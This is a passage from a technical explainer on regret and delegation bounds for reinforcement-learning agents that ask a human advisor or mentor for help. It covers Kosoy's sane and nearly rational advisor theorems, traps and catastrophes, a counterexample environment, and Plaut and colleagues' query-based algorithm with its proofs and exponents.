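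The comparison is unfair to delegation because the entropic bound assumes that no action in any state is a trap. Kosoy also found that extending the argument to random transitions gave weaker rates, and so switched to Osband and Van Roy's technique. This gave total regret of order $\sqrt{n\ln n}$ for random transitions without resets or traps. The new bound depends on several dimensions of the class of environments but no longer on the entropy of the prior, so a well-informed prior doesn't improve it. Lu and Van Roy obtained regret bounds that depend on the agent's uncertainty about the environment, including for finite MDPs, but their agent has no advisor.

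The aim of Kosoy's series was to return to delegation with a better bound, and Kosoy doesn't seem to have published one. There are at least two obstacles:

- The $\sqrt{n\ln n}$ result requires every state to have the same long-run value. This excludes even a fair gamble between permanent outcomes, which counts as safe in the 2019 paper. Kosoy noted that for delegation this would turn into a stricter condition on the advisor.
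- Part of the dependence on $N$ comes from the chance of dropping the true hypothesis. The proof bounds it by counting how many hypotheses the agent can drop, so a better measure of information leaves that term unchanged.

Entropy is also not enough without a dimension. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) illustrates this with a password game. The agent types 0s and 1s, and after a fixed number of digits it either reaches a state with reward 1 or has to start again. With 20 digits there are about a million passwords, so $\ln N$ is only 13.9, and an agent that knows the password can get from any state to any other in at most 39 steps. An agent that doesn't know it needs about 10 million keystrokes on average. No bound that depends only modestly on entropy and diameter is large enough to account for that many. Adding the prediction dimension $D$ makes the bound large enough, because each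 wrong guess excludes one password and $D$ is $2^{20}-1$.

The game also shows that some growth with $N$ is unavoidable for delegating agents. The game has no traps, and an advisor who types at random hits the right digit half the time, so the advisor is $\varepsilon$-sane for every $\varepsilon$ below 1/2 and reveals nothing about the password. But 10 million keystrokes are far fewer than the delegation bound allows. With $C = 1$, even the average bound falls below 1 only at a horizon of $2.4\times10^{15}$.

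Dimension also matters in other settings where agents ask for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) divides the possible inputs into many sections, and learning the correct action in one doesn't help the agent in the others. With a million steps, 1,000 requests for help and 10,000 sections, the agent never asks about at least 90% of the sections and has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk of catastrophe, but the agent makes so many that catastrophe becomes almost certain as the number of steps grows. The number of sections also grows with the number of steps, so the class of possible mentors has infinite dimension. Plaut and colleagues later obtained sublinear regret and sublinear queries with irreversible dynamics and infinitely many states, without a count of hypotheses. Their assumptions differ from Kosoy's, so their result doesn't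 extend the entropic bound.

### The truth has to be on the list

All versions of the delegation bound assume that one of the $N$ hypotheses is exactly right. A grid of 0.1, 0.2 and so on doesn't satisfy this assumption if a true probability is 0.137. A finer grid comes closer, but with 100 values per probability the five-state example has $10^{20}$ hypotheses, and the true value may still lie between two grid points.

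*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives a more general reason to doubt the assumption. An agent can only plan with hypotheses that are simple enough to compute with, and the real world is not that simple. Learning theorists have studied prediction extensively when the truth is outside the hypothesis class, but they have much less theory for reinforcement learning in that case. One kind of result adds a second term to the regret bound, proportional to the horizon and to the distance between the true environment and the nearest hypothesis.

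When an environment has traps, even a small distance between probabilities can be fatal. A lever with a one-in-a-million chance of killing the agent on each pull differs from a harmless lever by only that probability, but an agent that pulls it 100 million times will almost certainly die.

The safety test does not protect the agent from a danger that is missing from all its hypotheses. Suppose an agent faces ten levers, one of which gives a reward. It believes that all ten are harmless and that the advisor picks at random. Every lever passes the test, so the agent never delegates. If one of the other nine is lethal, a real advisor would avoid it, but the agent never sees this because it never watches the advisor. If the lethal and rewarding levers are placed at random, the agent pulls the lethal one before the rewarding one in half of all runs.

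### How much better could a bound be?

The known upper bound on total regret is of order $n^{3/4}$. A short argument shows that no algorithm can guarantee better than order $n^{1/2}$, even with two hypotheses and no traps.

Suppose a bandit has two actions, $a$ and $b$, each with reward 0 or 1. Under the first hypothesis, the reward is 1 with probability $1/2+\delta$ for $a$ and $1/2-\delta$ for $b$. Under the second hypothesis, these probabilities are swapped. The advisor picks an action by tossing a coin. Every action is safe, so this advisor is $\varepsilon$-sane for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/2, but its choices have the same distribution under both hypotheses. The agent therefore learns no more by delegating than by picking an action itself.

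The agent can only learn from rewards, and each reward carries at most about $8\delta^2$ nats of evidence. Now let $\delta = 1/(4\sqrt n)$:

1. Over $n$ steps, the evidence adds up to at most about 0.5 nats.
2. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities of any event under the two hypotheses then differ by at most 0.5.
3. On each step, the chances of a wrong action under the two hypotheses therefore add up to at least 0.5, so the average chance is at least 1/4.
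4. A wrong action costs $2\delta$, so the agent loses at least $\delta/2$ per step on average.

With discounting, the first $n$ steps carry about 63% of the total weight. Total regret is therefore at least about $0.08\sqrt n$ under one of the two hypotheses. At $n = 10^8$, this lower bound is about 790 units of reward, while the upper bound from the corollary with $C = 1$ is about 4 million.

The two hypotheses in this argument get closer together as the horizon grows. For any fixed pair, the agent eventually learns which action is better and its total regret stays bounded. The lower bound still applies to Kosoy's result, because that result uses the same constant $C$ for every problem.

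Tightening the two loose steps would narrow the gap to between $n^{1/2}$ and $n^{2/3}$ for a fixed number of hypotheses. Kosoy's later bound for the setting without traps matches $n^{1/2}$ up to a logarithmic factor. Nobody seems to have shown that traps must make the rate worse when a sane advisor is available.

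## Bounds for better and worse advisors

Kosoy also proved guarantees for two advisors who differ from the sane one. One is nearly rational, and the agent can learn the rewards from that advisor's choices. The other can't reliably prevent a disaster that already threatens, so the agent has to do better than its advisor to survive.

### An advisor who is nearly rational

In Kosoy's 2017 result on inverse learning, only the advisor sees the reward. The agent observes what happens after each action but has to infer from the advisor's choices which outcomes are worth having. Each hypothesis therefore includes an environment, an advisor and a reward function. The environments are more general than MDPs, because the next observation and the reward may depend on the whole history.

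Let $L(a)$ be the normalised value that the advisor would lose by taking action $a$ instead of the best action. The advisor is $\beta$-rational if, after every history,

$$v(a)\;\le\;e^{-\beta L(a)}\,\max_b v(b),$$

where $v(a)$ is the probability that it takes $a$. The advisor's likeliest action must then be optimal, since otherwise the inequality would require its probability to be smaller than itself. A sane advisor may take it only rarely, but a $\beta$-rational advisor has to take it at least as often as any other.

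By Kosoy's theorem, the agent's normalised regret goes to zero under every hypothesis if $\beta$ grows faster than $n^{2/3}$ as the horizon $n$ grows.

The condition is very strict about large losses and lenient about small ones. Suppose there are three actions. The first gives a reward of 1 and changes nothing, the second gives a reward of 0 and changes nothing, and the third leads to a reward of 0 forever. The second action loses one step's reward, so its $L$ is $1/n$, while the third has an $L$ of about 1. If $n = 10^8$ and $\beta = n^{3/4} = 10^6$, the advisor may take the second action 99% as often as the first, but it may take the third with a probability of at most $e^{-1{,}000{,}000}$.

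An advisor who satisfies the inequality exactly, with probabilities proportional to $e^{-\beta L(a)}$, is a soft maximiser and always has some chance of entering a trap. Regret can still be sublinear because this chance shrinks as the horizon grows. The theorem considers a series of advisors as well as a series of agents, and the advisor for a longer horizon is more careful. If the chance of falling into a trap were instead fixed at $p$, the agent would lose about $pn$, which is linear regret.

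Kosoy gives another example to show that the requirement is mild in some environments. Suppose the reward depends only on the latest action and observation, and the advisor chooses by softmax on the next reward $r$, with probabilities proportional to $e^{cr}$ for a constant $c$. An action whose reward is $\Delta$ below the best loses $\Delta/n$ in normalised value, and the advisor takes it $e^{-c\Delta}$ times as often as the best one. This corresponds to $\beta = cn$, well above $n^{2/3}$.

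That example has no traps, and the advisor wouldn't qualify if there were any. In the three-action problem, the wasteful and ruinous actions both give a reward of 0 on the next step, so an advisor that considered only that reward would take them equally often. An advisor can qualify there only if it applies the softmax to long-run value.

If a human advisor's care doesn't increase with the horizon, the guarantee is useful only up to a certain horizon. With $\beta$ fixed at 1,000, it is useless beyond about 32,000 steps, where $n^{2/3}$ overtakes $\beta$.

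### Where the exponent 2/3 comes from

The agent keeps a belief over its hypotheses and drops the unlikely ones, much as in the later algorithm. On each step it computes every action's expected loss under this belief. If the lowest expected loss is at least $s/\beta$, the agent delegates. Otherwise it takes the action with that loss. $s$ sets how cautious the agent is, and choosing it well gives the exponent.

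When the agent acts alone, its expected loss per step is less than $s/\beta$. About $n$ steps matter, so these losses total at most about $ns/\beta$.

Delegating also loses reward, because the advisor makes mistakes. An action with loss $L$ contributes at most $Le^{-\beta L}$ to the advisor's expected loss. This is largest at $L = 1/\beta$, where it equals $1/(e\beta)$, so the expected loss from a delegation is at most $|A|/(e\beta)$. Medium-sized mistakes, worth about 100 steps of reward in the numbers above, can contribute the most, because smaller mistakes are frequent but lose little, and the advisor almost never makes larger ones.

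The number of delegations again depends on how much each one teaches the agent. Under any single hypothesis, some action is the advisor's favourite. If the agent delegates, however, every action has an expected loss of at least $s/\beta$. Averaged over the belief, every action must then be less popular than a favourite would be, by an amount of order $s$. The hypotheses therefore disagree about the advisor by about that much. By Pinsker's inequality, the information is at least of order the square of the disagreement, so

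$$\mathbb{E}[D]\;\le\;\frac{8|A|^2\ln N}{(1-1/e)^2\,s^2}\;\approx\;\frac{20\,|A|^2\ln N}{s^2},$$

where $D$ is the number of delegations. (As with the sane advisor, this limit applies to the imaginary version with the signal.)

Up to constants, the agent loses $ns/\beta$ by acting alone and $1/(s^2\beta)$ by delegating. A larger $s$ increases the first loss and reduces the second. The two losses are equal when $s = n^{-1/3}$, which gives about $n^{2/3}$ delegations and a loss of $n^{2/3}/\beta$ from each source. This is why $\beta$ has to grow faster than $n^{2/3}$.

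The agent can also drop the true hypothesis. The proof uses $s$ as the discard threshold too, so this adds a term of order $n^{-1/3}$ for a fixed number of hypotheses:

$$\text{normalised regret}\;\lesssim\;\frac{n^{2/3}}{\beta}+n^{-1/3}.$$

Kosoy later summarised the result as a total regret of order $n^{2/3}$. That rate holds only if $\beta$ grows at least as fast as $n$. With $\beta = n^{3/4}$, the theorem still applies, but the bound on total regret is of order $n^{11/12}$, which is barely sublinear.

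If the agent always delegated, the same reasoning would bound its loss only by about $n/\beta$, which goes to zero only if $\beta$ grows faster than $n$. For $\beta$ between $n^{2/3}$ and $n$, the agent therefore has a guarantee that its advisor lacks. In the three-action problem with $\beta = 10^6$, the advisor wastes nearly half of its steps, no matter how long the agent watches.

### What the agent learns by watching

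The three-action problem also shows how the threshold works. The agent doesn't know which action is which, so it has six hypotheses. It sees no rewards, and the rewarding and wasteful actions produce the same observations.

With $n = 10^8$ and $\beta = 10^6$, the agent learns almost immediately which action is ruinous, because the advisor uses only the other two. The agent takes much longer to tell those two apart, because each of the advisor's choices changes the odds by just 1%, and about half change them in the wrong direction.

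The agent stops delegating when the probability that its preferred action is the wasteful one falls below about 21.5%, which takes about 15,000 delegations on average. It then always takes its preferred action and learns nothing more. In about 21% of runs that action is the wasteful one, and the agent gets no reward from then on. Its normalised regret is therefore about 0.21, almost exactly $n^{2/3}/\beta$.

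The agent does much better with a more rational advisor. With $\beta = n$, the advisor takes the wasteful action 37% as often as the rewarding one. The agent then needs about 15 delegations and settles on the wrong action in about one run in a thousand.

In either case, the general formula would allow about 70 million delegations, which is most of the horizon. The number is this high because the formula also has to cover problems in which the advisor's choices reveal as little as the proof permits.

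### Ignorant and corrupted advisors

So far we have assumed that the advisor knows the true environment, which no person does. Kosoy relaxes this assumption by requiring the advisor to be nearly rational given its own beliefs about the environment. The agent must assume that these beliefs are calibrated, meaning that things the advisor gives a 70% chance are true 70% of the time. The agent then does nearly as well as the best policy anyone could choose with the advisor's beliefs.

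This guarantee is weaker than low regret in the true environment. If the advisor can't know which of two bridges will collapse, the agent may cross the wrong one. But the agent performs near-optimally in the true environment if the advisor's beliefs cover only environments that an agent could learn without making guesses that might be fatal.

To allow for corrupt states, Kosoy needs another strong assumption. Before any corruption happens, the advisor must act as if corruption would be followed by the worst possible behaviour from the agent. Kosoy considers this stricter than necessary, because by the time corruption happens, the agent may have learned enough to recognise it and continue without advice.

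The list of hypotheses can be countably infinite. For each horizon, the agent uses only the first part of the list, and this part grows with the horizon. Every hypothesis is eventually included, but the theorem no longer gives a rate, because a hypothesis far down the list may be included only at a very long horizon. The same construction works with a sane advisor.

### Better regret or fewer questions

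At $n = 10^8$, ignoring constants, Kosoy's 2019 theorem for a sane advisor bounds total regret by a million units (order $n^{3/4}$) and delegations by 100 (order $n^{1/4}$). For the nearly rational advisor with $\beta = n$, both bounds are about 215,000.

The number of delegations differs because the agents can learn different amounts from one choice. When a proposal fails the sane agent's test, two hypotheses differ sharply in what they predict about the advisor, so the guaranteed information falls only in proportion to the discard threshold. The inverse-learning agent often has to detect a small difference in frequencies, so its guaranteed information falls with the square of its threshold. The sane agent also sees rewards, so it can distinguish actions of similar quality by trying them itself.

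If the advisor's time is expensive, the number of delegations matters more than the regret. Kosoy points out that the inverse-learning problem can include a penalty for each delegation without much change to the proof. If the penalty were 100 units of reward, the total penalty at $n = 10^8$ would be about 21.5 million units with the nearly rational advisor and 10,000 with the sane one.

Sanity and $\beta$-rationality don't imply each other. A sane advisor can prefer a poor action to the best one, so it need not be $\beta$-rational. A soft maximiser is $\beta$-rational, but it takes every action with positive probability, including fatal ones, so it isn't sane if there are traps.

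### Two environments that look alike for too long

The sane-advisor theorem covers only finite MDPs. Kosoy expected it to extend to many other environments, including finite ones in which the agent sees only part of the state, but constructed a counterexample showing that it can't extend to all environments.

The agent has three actions: $a$, $b$ and "commit". It receives no reward until it commits, and it can usefully commit only once. If it commits after $\ell$ steps, it receives a reward of 0 or 1 on each of the next $\ell$ steps and no reward after that. In the first environment, the chance of a 1 on each of those steps is the share of $a$ among the actions taken before committing, and in the second it is the share of $b$.

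Suppose the first environment is the true one. An agent that knows this takes $a$ until it commits. If it commits after $\ell$ steps, its normalised utility is approximately

$$e^{-\ell/n}-e^{-2\ell/n}.$$

Committing early leaves only a short period of rewards, while committing late delays the rewards. The best time to commit is $\ell = n\ln 2$, or about $0.69n$, which gives a utility of 1/4.

Taking $b$ once by mistake lowers the share of $a$ by $1/\ell$. The rewards last for $\ell$ steps, so the agent loses only one unit of reward before discounting, which seems no worse than a short-term mistake in an ordinary environment. Under a definition of sanity that allows short-term mistakes, an advisor should therefore count as sane if it tosses a coin between $a$ and $b$ whenever the optimal policy would take $a$, and commits whenever the optimal policy would commit. Each toss still gives the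 right action with probability one half. A sane advisor in the second environment can toss the same coin.

The agent now has no way to learn which environment it is in before it commits. Until then, both environments produce identical observations, and the advisor's answers are coin tosses in both, so asking more often doesn't help. After the agent commits, the rewards reveal which environment it is in, but by then it can't change the share of $a$ and $b$.

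The two advisors can differ a little before the commitment, although Kosoy's argument treats them as identical until then. This is because the best time to commit depends on the actions taken so far. If the agent has taken only $a$, a sane advisor commits after $0.69n$ steps in the first environment but waits in the second, where committing would earn nothing. This difference comes too late to help the agent. Committing before $0.69n$ steps is never optimal in either environment, whatever the agent has done, so the advisor's actions don't reveal which environment the agent is in until then.

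Even if the agent learned the full truth at that point, it would be too late to avoid linear regret. An agent that has taken only $a$ gets 0.25 in the first environment. In the second, it can switch to $b$ and commit later, but it gets at most about 0.094. Its average regret over the two environments is then about 0.08, and any other division of the early steps gives a higher average. The agent's total regret is therefore at least $0.08n$ in one of the two environments.

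In a fixed finite MDP, a safe action preserves long-run value exactly, and the loss from a recoverable mistake doesn't depend on the horizon. Here each wrong choice loses value of order $1/n$, but the agent makes order $n$ such choices before it gets any feedback. If we described the problem as an MDP, the state would have to include how many times the agent has taken $a$ and $b$. The number of states would then grow with the horizon, and so would $\tau$, the loss from a recoverable mistake, which the theorem requires to stay small compared with $n$.

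The nearly rational advisor doesn't have this problem, because it can't choose with equal probability between a good action and a slightly worse one at every horizon. With $\beta = n$, a wrong choice at the start loses about $0.36/n$, so a soft maximiser takes the right action about 59% of the time. The agent can identify the environment with high confidence after about a hundred delegations, long before it has to commit.

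One could instead strengthen the definition of sanity to exclude small losses that arrive far in the future. Kosoy thought this condition might be too strict to be useful and preferred to look for restrictions on the environment.

### An advisor who can't stop a catastrophe

Even the assumption that the advisor is sane can be too strong. Suppose a gas leak may cause an explosion at any moment. Each unnecessary delay adds to the risk and lowers long-run value, so a sane advisor would have to fix the leak in the best possible way. An agent with such an advisor is of little use against catastrophes that people can't already prevent.

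Kosoy therefore proved a bound for a weaker advisor. There are now three types of state. In secure states, the danger is over (Kosoy calls them "safe", but "secure" avoids confusion with safe actions). In dangerous states, a catastrophe threatens. In corrupt states, the catastrophe has happened or the signals have become unreliable.

In a dangerous state, each step can go wrong with probability $\delta$, with any result whatever, including catastrophe. The advisor may also behave arbitrarily badly there with probability $\delta$. To state what is required of it otherwise, Kosoy considers an idealised problem without these accidents. In that problem, the advisor must meet these conditions:

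- it never takes an action that could lead to a corrupt state;
- it never lowers long-run value, where time spent in danger counts as worthless;
- it takes the optimal policy's action with probability above $\varepsilon$ in every uncorrupted state.

The optimal policy must eventually reach a secure state. Let $m$ be the expected number of steps this takes in the idealised problem. Once the world is secure, the advisor must be fully sane and not return to danger.

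Kosoy regards the last requirement as fairly realistic. It means that the world can be arranged in a way that the advisor would endorse and in which the agent is no longer needed to prevent a catastrophe. By then the agent might even have built successors and shut itself down, in which case its later choices can't do any harm.

### How delay turns into risk

With the number of hypotheses, $\varepsilon$ and the secure part of the environment held fixed, the agent's normalised regret is at most of order

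$$\max(\delta n,\,1)\left(\frac mn\right)^{1/4}+m\delta.$$

The last term is the risk under even the optimal policy, since it spends about $m$ steps in danger and each step has a chance $\delta$ of going wrong.

The factor $(m/n)^{1/4}$ comes from the factor $(\tau/n)^{1/4}$ in the ordinary delegation bound. In the idealised problem, the recoverable-error cost $\tau$ is at most about $3m$ plus a constant, because the worst recoverable mistake is to prolong the danger.

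To find out how much this regret adds to the risk, Kosoy changes the rewards. In an auxiliary problem, each secure step pays 1 and each dangerous step pays at most 1/2, so an agent that lingers in danger loses at least half a unit per step. If its normalised regret in that problem is $\rho$, the expected number of dangerous steps, weighted by the discount, is at most

$$2m+2\rho n.$$

With $\rho$ of order $(m/n)^{1/4}$, the agent may spend about $n(m/n)^{1/4}$ extra steps in danger. Multiplying by $\delta$ gives the added risk of catastrophe.

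A second auxiliary problem keeps the original rewards, up to a constant factor, to make sure the agent also performs well in the ordinary sense. Kosoy puts both versions of every hypothesis on the agent's list. A single agent therefore has low regret in both problems, and the proof combines the two bounds.

The formula becomes simpler when catastrophes are frequent compared with the horizon, so that $\delta n$ is much larger than 1, and the danger can be ended quickly, so that $m$ is much smaller than $n$. The term $m\delta$ is then negligible, and normalised regret is at most of order

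$$\delta\,m^{1/4}\,n^{3/4}.$$

Unlike the other bounds, this one gets worse as the horizon grows, because an agent tuned for a longer horizon takes longer to learn and can spend more time in danger of a catastrophe. With $m = 10$ and $n = 10^8$, the bound allows the agent about 1.8 million steps in danger, although the optimal policy needs only 10. If $\delta$ is one in 10 million, the regret bound is 0.18, ignoring constants. If $\delta$ is one in a million, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative.

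For given $m$ and $\delta$, the full bound is lowest at a horizon of about $1/\delta$, where it is of order $(m\delta)^{1/4}$. When $\delta$ is one in 10 million, a horizon of 10 million steps reduces the bound from 0.18 to 0.03.

### A code that the advisor can't find

Kosoy's example shows that the agent can survive a danger that almost certainly destroys its advisor. It resembles the earlier password game, except that submitting a wrong code causes ruin. To make the world secure forever, the agent must enter a secret code of $k$ binary digits. It can type 0, type 1 or delete the last digit. Once all $k$ digits are in place, typing another digit submits the code. Every step of typing or deleting also causes ruin with probability $\delta$. The reward is 1 per step until ruin and 0 afterwards, so the agent only needs to avoid ruin.

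The advisor can recognise the code but has no idea how to find it:

| Digits entered | What the advisor does |
|---|---|
| Fewer than $k$ | picks each of the three actions with probability 1/3 |
| The right code | submits with probability $\varepsilon$, otherwise deletes a digit |
| A wrong code | submits with probability $\delta$, otherwise deletes a digit |

The agent has a list of $N$ candidate codes, one for each hypothesis, which the advisor's behaviour lacks. But it can't test a candidate by submitting it, because a wrong guess is fatal.

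Kosoy lets the problem get harder in a controlled way, with $n$ of order $k^6$ and $\delta$ of order $k^{-5}$. The optimal policy types the code and submits it, so $m$ is of order $k$. Then $\delta n$ is of order $k$ and $m/n$ is of order $k^{-5}$, which means that the simplified bound applies:

$$\delta\,m^{1/4}n^{3/4}=k^{-5}\cdot k^{1/4}\cdot k^{18/4}=k^{-1/4}.$$

The agent's chance of catastrophe therefore goes to zero as the code gets longer. The optimal policy's chance, $m\delta$, falls much faster, as $k^{-4}$.

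The advisor's chance of failing goes to 1 instead. It survives for about $k^5$ steps on average but must wander through $2^k$ possible codes. For $k = 40$, $\delta$ is about one in 100 million, and there are about 1.1 trillion codes. In a billion steps, the advisor has less than a 0.1% chance of coming across the right code, and it has less than a one-in-10,000 chance of surviving that long, so on its own it fails at least 99.9% of the time.

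At this $k$, the bound for the agent is still weak. Ignoring constants, it allows a 40% chance of catastrophe, and reducing that to 10% would require a 10,000-digit code and a horizon of $10^{24}$ steps.

The agent itself does much better. Suppose it has ten candidate codes, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and it drops any code whose probability falls below 1%. Typing digits passes the safety test, because the advisor might type either digit under every hypothesis. Submitting an entered candidate fails the test, because the advisor would refuse to submit it if any other candidate were right. So the agent delegates. If the advisor submits, the danger is over. If the advisor deletes a digit, the candidate becomes slightly less likely, and the agent retypes the digit and asks again.

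The agent drops a candidate after 23 to 44 refusals, depending on how many candidates are left, and later moves on to another. On average it delegates about 140 times in total. In about 4% of runs, it drops the right code and eventually submits a wrong one. Delay adds much less risk, only about 0.04% in total even if each candidate took up a planning interval of 4,000 steps.

Neither the agent nor the advisor could do this alone. Without the advisor, the agent would have to guess among ten codes and would cause ruin nine times out of ten. Kosoy compares the example to the approval-directed agents proposed by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which choose actions that a person would approve of. The digits entered so far are like a plan that the advisor can accept or reject. But Kosoy's agent chooses its actions for their long-term results, and the advisor's approval is evidence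 about those results.

### The bounds side by side

Kosoy states no limit on delegations for the catastrophe result, but one can estimate it from *More precise regret bound for DRL*. The limit is inversely proportional to the discard threshold, and the tuned threshold there is proportional to $(\tau/n)^{1/4}$. Replacing $\tau$ with $m$ gives about $(n/m)^{1/4}$ delegations for fixed $N$ and $\varepsilon$. In the code example with $k = 40$, this is about 100, close to the 140 that the agent needs with ten candidates.

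The effect of the number of hypotheses, $N$, on the catastrophe bound is also unknown. In the same post, Kosoy made the dependence on $N$ explicit only for problems without catastrophes, and wrote that the result "can and should be extended" to problems with them.

The table leaves out constants and everything that stays fixed as the horizon grows. Its third row is the counterexample with the "commit" action.

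| Advisor | Environments | Agent sees rewards | Normalised regret | Delegations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly rational, with $\beta$ growing faster than $n^{2/3}$ | any | no | $n^{2/3}/\beta+n^{-1/3}$ | $n^{2/3}$ |
| Sane | finite MDPs | yes | $n^{-1/4}$ | $n^{1/4}$ |
| Sane, but free to make short-term mistakes | any | yes | can stay constant | no useful limit |
| Sane except for accidents with probability $\delta$ in danger | finite MDPs with dangerous states | yes, unless corrupted | $\delta m^{1/4}n^{3/4}$ if $\delta n$ is large and $m/n$ small | about $(n/m)^{1/4}$ (estimate) |

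## Later bounds for agents that query a mentor

Kosoy's theorem for a sane advisor assumes finitely many states and a finite list of hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues assume neither and still prove that both regret and the number of queries are sublinear in the horizon. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) proved a first version in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* by showing that an existing algorithm for avoiding catastrophe also earns high reward. The final version appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

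The agent makes a single run of $n$ steps, with no discounting. Each state is a point in a $d$-dimensional space. The advisor, here called a "mentor", follows a fixed policy $\pi$ that picks one action in each state.

### The advisor as the benchmark

Let $u_1, u_2, \ldots$ be the states the advisor would visit if it acted alone from the same start, and let $s_k$ and $a_k$ be the agent's own states and actions. Regret is

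$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{n} R(u_k,\pi(u_k))-\sum_{k=1}^{n} R(s_k,a_k)\right].$$

Under this definition, regret includes all the reward lost to permanent damage. If the advisor reaches a state that gives a reward of 1 forever and the agent ends up in one that gives a reward of 0 forever, the regret is $n-1$.

This guarantee sets a lower standard for the agent than Kosoy's does. In Kosoy's bandit, the agent has to find the best of ten actions even though its advisor picks at random. Here, regret is measured against the advisor, so if the advisor always takes a worthless action, an agent that earns nothing has no regret. The algorithm learns only from the advisor's choices, not from rewards, so it can't deliberately improve on the advisor. Regret against an optimal policy also includes the advisor's own shortfall, so the guarantee covers it only if the advisor is optimal.

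With finitely many states, this goal is easy to reach. The agent can delegate on its first visit to each state and repeat the advisor's action on every later visit. It then behaves exactly like the advisor, so it has no regret and delegates at most $|S|$ times, even if there are traps. The problem becomes hard when the agent may never see the same state twice.

### What the agent can carry over between states

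To use advice from one state in another, the agent needs some link between them. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization". For some constant $L$ and any two states $s$ and $s'$,

$$\big\|P(s,\pi(s))-P(s,\pi(s'))\big\|_{TV}\;\le\;L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

$P(s,a)$ is the distribution of the next state, and the left side is the total variation distance between two such distributions. In words, if the agent in $s$ takes the action the advisor would take in a nearby state $s'$, the next state has nearly the same distribution as if the agent had taken the right action for $s$.

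The left side is zero wherever the advisor takes the same action in both states. The condition therefore matters only near places where the advisor switches actions, and there the two actions must have similar effects. A cliff edge missing from the agent's description of the state would violate it. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the cancer risk jumps at 3 mm, a good description would place a 3 mm spot far from a 3.1 mm spot. The agent doesn't need to know $L$ or the coordinates, but it must be able to measure the distance from its current state to earlier ones.

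The advisor's policy must also come from a class that is simple enough to learn, and the agent must know this class. Two standard measures of complexity apply when there are two actions:

- The VC dimension is the largest number of states on which the class allows every possible pattern of actions.
- The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible predictor by choosing the states one at a time.

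Suppose the advisor brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some distance that the agent doesn't know. The class of such policies has a VC dimension of 1, because no policy in it brakes at 20 metres but not at 10. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an opponent can always present a distance in the middle of the remaining range and make the agent guess again.

The theorem holds if the Littlestone dimension is finite. If only the VC dimension is finite, the states must also be "$\sigma$-smooth", which rules out such an opponent. This means that the next state falls in any region with a probability of at most $1/\sigma$ times the region's share under some fixed baseline distribution. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and a uniform baseline, the next state falls in a region that fills 0.1% of the space with a probability of at most 10%. A trap that the agent can never leave must fill at least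 1% of the space, because the next state falls in it with a probability of 1.

For more than two actions, the agent can run a separate yes-or-no predictor for each one.

### The algorithm

In the smooth case, the agent first replaces the policy class with a finite list. Every policy in the class must agree with some policy on the list, except on a share $1/n$ of the baseline. Each listed policy starts with the same weight. The agent then repeats these steps:

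1. Observe the state and propose an action at random, with a probability equal to the total weight of the policies that choose it.
2. Look through the stored states in which the advisor took the proposed action. If none lies within a distance $r$ of the current state, delegate, and store the state together with the advisor's action.
3. If there is such a state, take the proposed action.
4. With probability $K/n$, whatever happened before, use the advisor's choice in this state to update the weights. Divide the weight of every policy that disagrees with it by $e$, and rescale.

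The second step plays the same role as Kosoy's safety test. Kosoy's agent checks whether the advisor might take the action under every surviving hypothesis, while this agent checks whether the advisor has already taken it in a nearby state.

In the fourth step, the agent can query the advisor without delegating to it. In a familiar state, the agent sees what the advisor would have done but still acts on its own proposal. Kosoy's agent never gets this kind of advice.

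With a VC dimension of 5 and a horizon of 100 million, the proof allows the list to contain about $10^{48}$ policies. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

### From few mistakes to high reward

The proof has three parts, each of which turns a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one. To follow it with numbers, take states on a line of length 1, two actions, $L = 1$, a policy class with a Littlestone dimension of 5 and $n = 10^8$. The published settings are

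$$K=n^{\frac{2d+1}{2d+2}},\qquad r=n^{-\frac1{d+1}},$$

which here gives a million random queries and a radius of 0.0001.

**Predicting the advisor.** A learner that sees the advisor's choice on every step can predict the next choice with at most 5 mistakes in total, using a different predictor from the weighted vote. The agent sees the choice on a random 1% of steps and learns only from those. Because it picks these steps at random, each mistake on them corresponds to about 100 mistakes overall, so the expected total is at most 500. With a VC dimension of $c$ and smooth states, the bound of 5 becomes one of order $c\ln n+1/\sigma$.

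The agent acts on a wrong proposal only if the advisor took the same action in a situation within a distance of 0.0001 of the current one. By local generalization, each such mistake changes the probability of any outcome by at most 0.0001, so the damage from 500 mistakes is at most 0.05.

The agent must also delegate in unfamiliar states. For each action, the stored states in which the proposal was right are more than 0.0001 apart, so there are at most about 10,000 of them. With two actions and at most 500 cases in which the proposal was wrong, the agent delegates at most about 20,500 times in such states. Nearly all of its queries are therefore the random ones, which it makes to learn the policy rather than to avoid immediate danger.

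**Turning safety into reward.** The damage bound holds for any definition of a bad outcome that satisfies local generalization. The agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on the definition, and the same run satisfies the bound for all such definitions. Plaut and colleagues can therefore define the bad outcome as "the next state is in region $X$", where $X$ can differ at each step. The agent's chance of being in any region at any time is then at most 0.05 below the advisor's.

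They then split regret into two parts by asking what the advisor's actions would have earned on the agent's path:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_k \big[R(u_k,\pi(u_k))-R(s_k,\pi(s_k))\big]}_{\text{worse states}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_k \big[R(s_k,\pi(s_k))-R(s_k,a_k)\big]}_{\text{worse actions}}.$$

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent loses at most 0.05 units per step from being in worse states, or 5 million units over the run. It loses at most one unit each time it mistakenly takes a worse action, or 500 units in total.

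This proof doesn't involve long-run value. Kosoy requires that safe actions keep long-run value constant because Kosoy's agent ends up in different states from its advisor. The agent here stays safe by visiting nearly the same distribution of states as its advisor, which is also why it can't be expected to do better than the advisor.

### The exponents

With the published settings, regret and queries have the same power of the horizon:

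$$\text{regret}=O\!\left(L\,n^{\frac{2d+1}{2d+2}}\left(c\ln n+\tfrac1\sigma\right)\right),\qquad \text{queries}=O\!\left(n^{\frac{2d+1}{2d+2}}\left(c+\tfrac1\sigma+\mathbb{E}[w^d]\right)\right),$$

where $c$ is the VC or Littlestone dimension and $w$ is the largest distance between any two states the agent visits. In the Littlestone case, the term $1/\sigma$ disappears.

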